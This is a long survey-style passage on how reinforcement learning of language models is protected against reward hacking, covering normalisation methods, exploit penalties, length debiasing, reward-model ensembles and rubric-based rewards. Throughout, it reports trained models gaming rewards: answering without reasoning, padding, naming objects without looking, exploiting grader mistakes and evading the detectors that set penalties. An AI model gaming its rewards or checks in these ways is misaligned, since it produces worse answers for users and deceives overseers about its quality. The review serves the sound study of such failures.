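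In the other task, language models followed general instructions. One reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other encouraged answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first score and lowered the second. MO-GRPO left both close to where they started, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. It could equally mean that the model learned very little. The researchers used no outside judge for this task.

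### When changing a weight does almost nothing

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then normalises the combined result across the whole training batch. It addresses a different loss of information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point from each of two rewards. If the answers earn totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If they earn 0 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the second answer is now better on both rewards. GDPO's first step makes the advantages twice as large in the second case as in the first.

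*BalCapRL* (2026), which uses a variant of GDPO to train image-captioning models, includes a proof that adding rewards first discards information about how much each reward contributed to an answer's total. This matters when the weights are wrong, because with the right weights two answers with the same total are equally good and there is no reason to train the model to favour either.

Separate normalisation can't break every such tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one measure and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer totals 1, so GRPO gets no training signal. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights each answer's two normalised scores cancel exactly, so someone still has to decide which measure matters more.

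In training language models to use software tools, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent for one model and from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent for a larger one. These figures are averages over five runs. The models also followed the required format slightly more often. Other researchers soon adopted GDPO for search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), image prompts in *APE* (2026) and turning music into computer programs in *Decomposer* (2026).

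Liu and colleagues tested changing weights directly in their mathematics experiments. They gave models 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for keeping it under 4,000 tokens, or word fragments. All three models learned to write short answers, but their accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, was lower after training than before. It fell with both GRPO and GDPO, though less with GDPO.

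The researchers then lowered the weight on length for one model. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the objectives, since models tend to maximise an easy reward first, whatever its weight.

Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 60 per cent of the time with a long answer and 30 per cent with a short one. If the weight on length is w, a long answer scores 0.6 on average and a short one scores 0.3 + w. Short answers score higher whenever w is above 0.3, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all lead to the same behaviour.

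Giving the length point only for correct answers worked better, because the model could no longer make up for a wrong answer by keeping it short. In the example, a short answer would then earn 0.3 × (1 + w), which is more than a long one earns only if w is above 1. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the original 85.6. Changing the weight on length also now had a steady effect.

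In a programming task, Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, errors fell on all four test sets, but the share of test cases passed also fell, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Under GRPO, that share rose on three of the four sets. So the results don't clearly show that the new reward shifted the problem from errors to correctness.

All of these tests used new questions but measured the same qualities that training rewarded. They can show whether a model balances accuracy against length, but they would not detect a decline in another quality, such as how clearly the model explains a proof.

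### What no set of weights can reach

A weighted sum can't select some good compromises, even when every quality is measured. Suppose a factory has three plans that score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on output and quality. With equal weights, the balanced plan gets 8 points and the others get 10. Unequal weights favor one of the extreme plans even more. To choose the balanced plan, planners would need a different kind of rule, such as a minimum for each score.

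Weights can affect an unmeasured quality only indirectly. For example, a designer might lower all of them. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports this when rewards draw effort away from work that nobody can measure.

In GRPO, however, reducing every weight by the same proportion leaves the advantages unchanged, because the algorithm divides the total reward by its standard deviation. To weaken the incentive, a developer has to change something else, such as how strongly training penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour.

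## Adding penalties for known exploits

The commonest repair in reinforcement learning is to find an exploit, write a test that detects it, and subtract points whenever the test is positive. If r is the original reward, the new one is

R = r − λ1·h1 − λ2·h2 − ... − λk·hk

Each h is 1 if the agent's answer shows a particular exploit and 0 if it doesn't, and each λ is the size of a penalty. The cleaning robot's penalty for covering dirt with a rug was one example.

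An agent's response to a penalty depends on its other options. Suppose a chatbot earns 5 points for honest work, 9 for flattering the user and 7 for padding its answers. A penalty of 1 for flattery doesn't change its behavior, because flattery still earns 8. A penalty of 5 cuts flattery to 4, and the chatbot switches to padding. Honest work earns the most only if the designer also penalizes padding by more than 2 points.

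### Two penalties in a medical quiz

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on language models answering multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The prompt told the model to reason step by step in one marked section and then give a letter in another. Models could earn the reward for a correct letter while ignoring the rest of the instructions. Some stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside the section meant for it. Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for each:

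R = correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced reasoning

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. For the early-answer penalty, a program measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty equals the highest similarity if that exceeds a threshold, and is otherwise zero. The other penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

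The reward adds the terms together, so a correct answer can still outweigh a penalty. A correct answer given without careful reasoning, with a similarity of 0.8, earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer earns 0.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions. They tested the models on 200 questions from the same source and 200 health questions from another benchmark. The table compares each model with a version fine-tuned without the penalties. All figures are percentages.

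| Model and test | Gaming, no penalties | Gaming, penalties | Accuracy, no penalties | Accuracy, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same source | 11 | 6 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama, other source | 32 | 36 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen, same source | 23 | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen, other source | 45 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

Qwen's gaming fell sharply on both tests, with no loss of accuracy. Llama's results are much weaker. Its gaming rate rose by four percentage points on the unfamiliar questions, but that is a difference of 8 answers out of 200 and could easily be due to chance.

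The bigger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti measured gaming with the same detectors that set the penalties, so a model could lower its measured gaming rate just by evading a detector. For example, the penalty for misplaced reasoning counts only words before the reasoning section, so a model could move the surplus text to the end. It could also give away the answer in words that resemble none of the listed phrases. Tarek and Beheshti did not search for such new exploits, and they left a wider range of hacking to future work. Such evasion is plausible, since reworded plans got past the patches in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations.

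Two further checks don't provide the missing evidence. Fifteen people compared pairs of answers and strongly preferred the penalised Llama's to those of the original Llama, but the original had no fine-tuning, so the preference may not be due to the penalties. Two language models also scored answers for reward hacking, and their scores had a correlation of zero. In another test, with varied detection thresholds, the overall violation rate was 13 per cent without the penalties and 2 per cent with them. Nearly all the violations were misplaced reasoning, so the early-answer penalty had hardly anything to correct.

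Penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning may also teach it to hide a behaviour there without giving it up.

### Correcting for length

Length is the exploit that researchers have tried hardest to remove from reward models. In the test data for *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people preferred the longer of two answers 66 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on such data picked the answer people preferred in 86.8 per cent of the pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 39.3 per cent of the others. A policy trained on that reward can raise its score by writing more.

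The simplest way to stop a model from earning reward through longer answers is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token. ODIN instead removes length from the reward model, which it gives two outputs whose sum must predict people's choices. One output is trained to correlate with length as closely as possible, and the other to have no correlation with it. Only the second output is then used as the reward. This brought the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

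Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers were about equally long, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with a length penalty. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning held steady or rose slightly. This is reasonable evidence that ODIN improved answers without damaging those abilities, but the researchers did not test for other kinds of hacking.

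Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN under harder conditions in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Chen and colleagues had taken their preference data and training prompts from a single dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained ODIN on one collection of preferences and then used it on prompts from another. The reward model and the policy both started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The policy trained on 20,000 prompts, and the researchers kept another 1,000 for testing. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters and trained on the full second collection, stood in for the true objective.

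Zhang and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers, with n as high as 405. The answers ODIN chose scored modestly higher on the larger model as n increased. But when they trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the larger model's score fell. They concluded that correcting for length alone does not prevent reward hacking. But the falling score doesn't show what the policy was exploiting, so the gaming may have moved elsewhere when ODIN corrected for length, or it may have been there all along.

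### Shorter answers and more mistakes

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested directly for displacement. They used GRPO to train a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They tried three penalty strengths, with four random seeds for each, and then measured several things the penalty did not target. In this table, the penalty is in points per 100 tokens, and everything except length is in per cent.

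| | Original model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Right answers abandoned after a user objects | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty did not have these effects, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that the pressure to earn reward shifted from length to confidence.

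A plausible mechanism for that shift is that reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so deleting a hedge both shortens an answer and raises its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that one reward model, given the same wrong answer with and without an expression of uncertainty, scored the uncertain version higher in 2.4 per cent of cases on a general-knowledge test. A correction raised that to 47.1 per cent. These figures describe the reward model's scores, not the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

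But confidence explains only a small part of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Removing hedges doesn't make correct answers wrong, so something else must have made the model less accurate. The heavy penalty may have disrupted a small model.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length gaming to remove. A penalty of 4 more than reversed this increase, and the accompanying drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell with a penalty of 8, which made answers shorter than the original model's. Even then, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy was wide, from 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that too strong a penalty can seriously harm accuracy,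 but weaker evidence that a moderate one would.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that this check cannot distinguish a successful repair from one that makes the policy worse, even if the checker knows the true value of every answer in the set. A policy trained on the repaired reward will write different answers, which the set may not represent well.

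Their proof uses a simple model in which the reward gives length a weight of 1. If the designer removes length from the reward, the average level of any other quality changes by

−(covariance of that quality with length) / β

The covariance is measured across the original model's answers, before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model. When β is 1, removing the reward for length lowers accuracy by 0.5 if the original model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a covariance of 0.5, and raises it by 0.5 if they tend to be less accurate, with a covariance of −0.5. A collection of answers from other models could look the same in both cases.

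To test whether a repair reduces gaming or moves it elsewhere, researchers can train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, then compare the two on the true objective and on other features that might be gamed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found none that reported all of this. In five, the true score fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported a better policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift, though those repairs may still have worked. Lamparth and colleagues also count any change in an untargeted feature as redirection, even a decrease, so redirection is a broader category than displacement.

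Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all the answers to one benchmark's prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers. In three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Using the corrected models to select answers lowered quality on that benchmark in two cases and raised it in two others.

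### Extra terms for questions about images

Models that take images can also cheat by guessing from the text and ignoring the picture, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a common pattern. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adding terms to the reward helps. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

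The simplest reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal. The next version added points for keywords that matched a reference answer. A third added points for mentioning visual evidence and penalties for describing things that weren't in the image, again by matching keywords. A much larger model, which played no part in this training, judged the results. The table shows the percentage of answers it classed as reward hacking for four model sizes, in billions of parameters.

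| Reward | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus answer keywords | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus visual keywords and penalties | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer reduced gaming at every size. The judge also rated answers better on average than before reinforcement learning, whereas the structure-only reward had made them worse. Even with the answer check, between 26 and 42 per cent of individual answers got worse.

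The visual terms undid part of the gain at every model size. Yao and colleagues blame the keyword check, which a model can pass by naming objects without looking for them. Adding a term thus gave the models a new way to score points without doing the task. The effect was larger on ambiguous questions, where the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 30.6 to 36.7 per cent.

In a separate chart-reading task, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a large model that checked the visual evidence. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that a visual term helps if its checker is reliable, which may be true, but they changed the task along with the checker. The large model they used in training was also the judge in their safety experiments. If it also judged the chart answers, some of the fall could come from answers that merely fit its biases.

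Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms, using a deliberately absurd reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, 48 to 53 per cent of answers were reward hacks. The share was 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO, while with DAPO it fell from 67.2 per cent for the smallest model to 45.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward with the smallest model, so part of its resistance to hacking may just be slower learning, in which case it might also learn more slowly from a good reward.

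### When new data works better than new terms

Extra terms can also fail without doing visible harm. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied models that read evidence about a claim, with each source labelled as more or less trustworthy. The models gave a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search for more evidence. Su and colleagues wanted the labels to affect confidence and searching, while the verdict depended on the evidence. To test this, they swapped the high-trust and low-trust labels without changing the evidence. In their main test, a 4-billion-parameter model changed 8.9 per cent of its confident verdicts.

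Researchers tried adding four reward terms, for confidence that followed trust, searching that followed trust, confidence that matched correctness, and verdicts that agreed with a separate language model. The share of changed verdicts rose by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Rewarding the model for giving the same verdict under both sets of labels did no better in that test.

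Changing the training data worked better. Without changing the reward, Su and colleagues showed the model each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and gave both versions the same correct verdict. The share of verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped fell by 7 to 35 per cent in four of six test settings. Accuracy held up in all six, and the model's confidence and searching still responded to the labels as intended. The repair therefore reduced the known fault, and nothing they measured suggested that the fault had moved elsewhere.

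The original data help explain this. Every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the label predicted the verdict. Khalifa and colleagues' best fix was also a change to the data. But the method had no detectable effect on a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Penalties that change during training

Most penalties require someone to know the exploit in advance, or else they correct the reward only once, a weakness that *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead kept adding penalties while the policy was learning. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

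- Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
- If it finds one in answers to at least two different prompts, it writes a description, and the system adds at most one new penalty.
- A smaller model checks every new answer against the current list, and each match costs 0.5 points.
- The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

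Baldo and colleagues tested this on replies to counselling patients and on short stories, training for 200 steps each time. They judged the results with outside benchmarks that were not part of the reward. "End" is the average over the last 50 steps.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
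| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Training on the reward model alone steadily raised the reward model's score, but quality peaked and then declined. The policy had come to begin about 60 per cent of its counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. With penalties, quality reached a higher peak and declined less afterwards.

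In counselling, the system found 20 habits to penalise. By the end of training, replies from the unpenalised policy showed more than four of these habits on average, while replies from the penalised policy showed fewer than two. The benchmark, which is more informative than this count of known habits, rates five qualities, including clinical competence and ethical conduct. The penalised policy finished ahead on all five, even compared with the unpenalised policy at its best. This is the strongest evidence so far that adding penalties can reduce gaming overall.

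Baldo and colleagues also tried to use what they had learned to fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new comparison, an answer without the known habits beat one with them. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, which went from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. But when they trained a policy on the retrained model, quality again rose and then fell. Most of the habits that emerged were new, so the gaming had moved. The retrained reward model again gave better results with changing penalties than on its own.

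Dynalize can only penalise an exploit that is already common enough to appear in a small sample. It would also miss an exploit that the large model wrongly rated as good work. Quality still fell slightly from its peak in both tasks.

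## Scoring with several reward models or a rubric

A penalty works only on exploits that a person or program has noticed. Using several reward models might also guard against unknown exploits. If five models score every answer and each makes different mistakes, an answer that one model wrongly scores highly should still get low scores from the other four. A rubric, which is a list of separately graded criteria, might help in a similar way because an answer has to satisfy many criteria at once.

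This works only if the judges' errors are not shared. If all five models overrate long answers, a long answer will fool them all.

### Combining reward models

Researchers call a group of reward models an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true objective. They had it pick the better answer in each pair and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. Each ensemble usually had five of these small models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

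Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for the variance, which measures how much the models disagree. In this invented example, the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 19 | 7 | 4 | −11 |
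| Fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the scores of five reward models favours an answer that one model scores far too high. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores rejects that answer, but none of these methods rejects an answer that all five models overrate.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the true score by up to about 30 per cent compared with a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges, the ensembles' advantage grew to as much as 75 per cent. With the flipped labels, the true score eventually began to fall under the plain average, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

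Hacking was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced it, but stopping it also took a small penalty for straying from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse. Using more than four or five reward models brought little further gain.

This was a favourable test for ensembles, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the true objective, and the labels were flipped at random. Human judgements contain systematic biases, which every reward model trained on them can learn.

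Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and found more hacking. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, so that they could compare ensembles built from one language model with ensembles built from different ones. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about a trained policy's answers, especially when they came from different language models.

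Those differences made ensembles more useful. In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The larger model preferred the pick 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made it, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble built on one original model did, and 90 per cent when an ensemble built on five did.

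Even the more varied ensembles shared several errors:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the human data had that format.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has less to get wrong.

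Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the human data, where all the reward models extend the same pattern too far. The models then give these answers similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement between them has no effect.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula that shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Suppose J judges have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Averaging their scores is then worth as much as averaging the scores of

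J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than 2. When Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

That estimate is rough, because another learned judge stood in for true quality. Any random errors by that judge would make the whole panel seem wrong in the same direction, and the estimate would be too low. If the judge shared the panel's biases, they would not show up as errors, and the estimate could be too high.

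A panel's scores alone can't show whether its judges share an error. If four judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all four may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab proved that detecting a shared error requires either some outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about the errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how such errors can persist when AI judges replace people. The reward inherits the judges' blind spots, and if the policy and the judges adapt to each other, both can end up with the same blind spots.

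Harder optimisation also uses up some of the protection. With independent, normally distributed errors, the average error of the most overrated of K candidates grows roughly in proportion to

√(ln K / effective number of judges)

Searching 1,024 candidates instead of 32 therefore raises it as much as halving the effective number of judges.

Afrin and Shihab used panels of up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of all five judges found a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge at a time (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. But the small model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of them right, and most problems had no correct answer to choose, so the test was unlikely to detect modest differences.

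### Scoring separate qualities

Another way to make the scores differ is to use a multi-attribute reward model, which separately scores qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. It learns from answers that people or language models have rated on each quality. These ratings are harder to collect than choices between two answers, so the scores are often less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN did not prevent reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, and tested whether attribute scores would do better. Another earlier method, GRM, which also trains the reward model to write text, improved quality in reinforcement learning, but quality fell as n grew in best-of-n selection.

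Zhang and colleagues first trained an attribute model and an ordinary preference model separately and combined their scores. In reinforcement learning, the combination beat both earlier methods. In best-of-n selection, it did worse than the preference model alone, which they blame on the weak attribute scores.

They then built a single network with two outputs, a preference score and a set of attribute scores, and trained it on both kinds of data. This joint model beat all the others in both tests. Its preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. So the attribute ratings seem to have helped by changing what the network learned rather than by adding terms to the reward.

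Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The guarantee covers only the average, so an answer could still score very high on helpfulness while being badly wrong. They used a larger reward model as the judge, so an exploit that also raised that model's score would have looked like an improvement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, asked how much weight each attribute should get. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is high when the rule's scores are spread evenly across the scale and low when most answers get the same score. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and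 −0.84 on another. ENCORE therefore gives a rule with entropy H a weight proportional to

e^(−H/2)

Li and colleagues compared this weighting with simpler ones on a benchmark of safety questions. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reward model ranked the better answer higher, for two versions of the Llama model.

| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
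| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 88.5 | 83.1 |

With Llama 3.1, most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights came from one of the benchmark's five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent. Accuracy on the other four changed by at most 2 points.

Li and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that the rater was close to guessing. That seems true of these ten rules but needn't be true of others. A rule with scores of 4 or 5 for preferred answers and 1 or 2 for rejected ones would have high entropy and still rank every pair correctly. They also tested only how well the reward model ranked existing answers and didn't train a policy on it, so the results don't show whether ENCORE's weights are harder to game.

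### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward starts with a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. Experts sometimes write these, but for large training sets developers often use a language model. Another language model, the grader, then marks which criteria each answer meets, and a program combines the results into one number.

Here is an invented rubric for answers to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever":

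| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains when to get urgent care | 5 |
| Recommends fluids | 2 |
| Recommends light clothing | 2 |
| Suggests recording the temperature | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 |

A common formula, ignoring the minus signs, is

reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight

An answer that only explains when to get urgent care scores (5 + 4) / 15 = 0.60. An answer that omits this but gives the three minor tips scores (6 + 4) / 15 = 0.67. The less useful answer gets the higher reward, even though the grader made no mistake.

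### When the grader is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how a policy exploits graders' mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading language models checked the grading.

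At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the grader's new decisions that a criterion was met were rejected by all three checkers. They also asked language models to rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The last column shows how the overall rating changed from the untrained model to the trained one.

| Subject and grader | Grader's agreement with checkers | New credits that checkers rejected | Change in overall rating |
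|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, cheap | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong | 92% | 15–21%, no rise | −0.95 |
| Science, cheap | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 92% | 19–28%, no rise | −0.31 |

About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another third, the grader inferred something that the answer should have stated. In the rest, the grader accepted answers that were on roughly the right topic but missed the specific point. This mix barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often without moving to new ones.

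The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

Since checking every answer with three leading models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had it write answers when shown the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the cheap grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the scores given by the three leading models peaked. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

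### When the grader is right and the answers get worse

A stronger grader reduced the loss but did not prevent it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three checker models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

On the seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

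Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains much of this. In a sample of 500 prompts with about 26 criteria each, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or padded. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. This evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

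*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. In its main experiments, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained with medical rubrics, and another language model then scored it on coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score used detailed criteria of the kind used in training. The appropriateness score used criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

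Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. In another case, the model didn't advise calling emergency services until more than 2,000 characters into its reply.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

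They then changed how the criteria produced a reward, and retrained the model each time:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
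| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose the fever rubric put urgent care and avoiding aspirin in one group, worth 9 points, and the three tips in another, worth 6. The answer that explains urgent care would still earn 0.60, but the one with only the tips would fall from 0.67 to 0.40.

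Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while new weights and shorter answers recovered almost none. A single overall score worked just as well as grouping. With either method, a policy could no longer earn separate points for each easy criterion.

Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the policy still being able to add up points across groups. But when they put every criterion into one group, which left nothing to add up, appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as before. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the criteria omit important faults, fits the remaining drop better.

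A model trained to imitate the example answers supplied with the rubrics, without a rubric reward, also improved in appropriateness, reaching 66.3. However, its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent.

The harm from rubric training also depended on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers could not explain why writing improved.

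### Changing the criteria during training

Over many training steps, a policy can learn to exploit the weak points of a fixed rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignored a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each step. It still scored all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, supplied the reward, and a stronger grader scored the policies on separate medical and science benchmarks.

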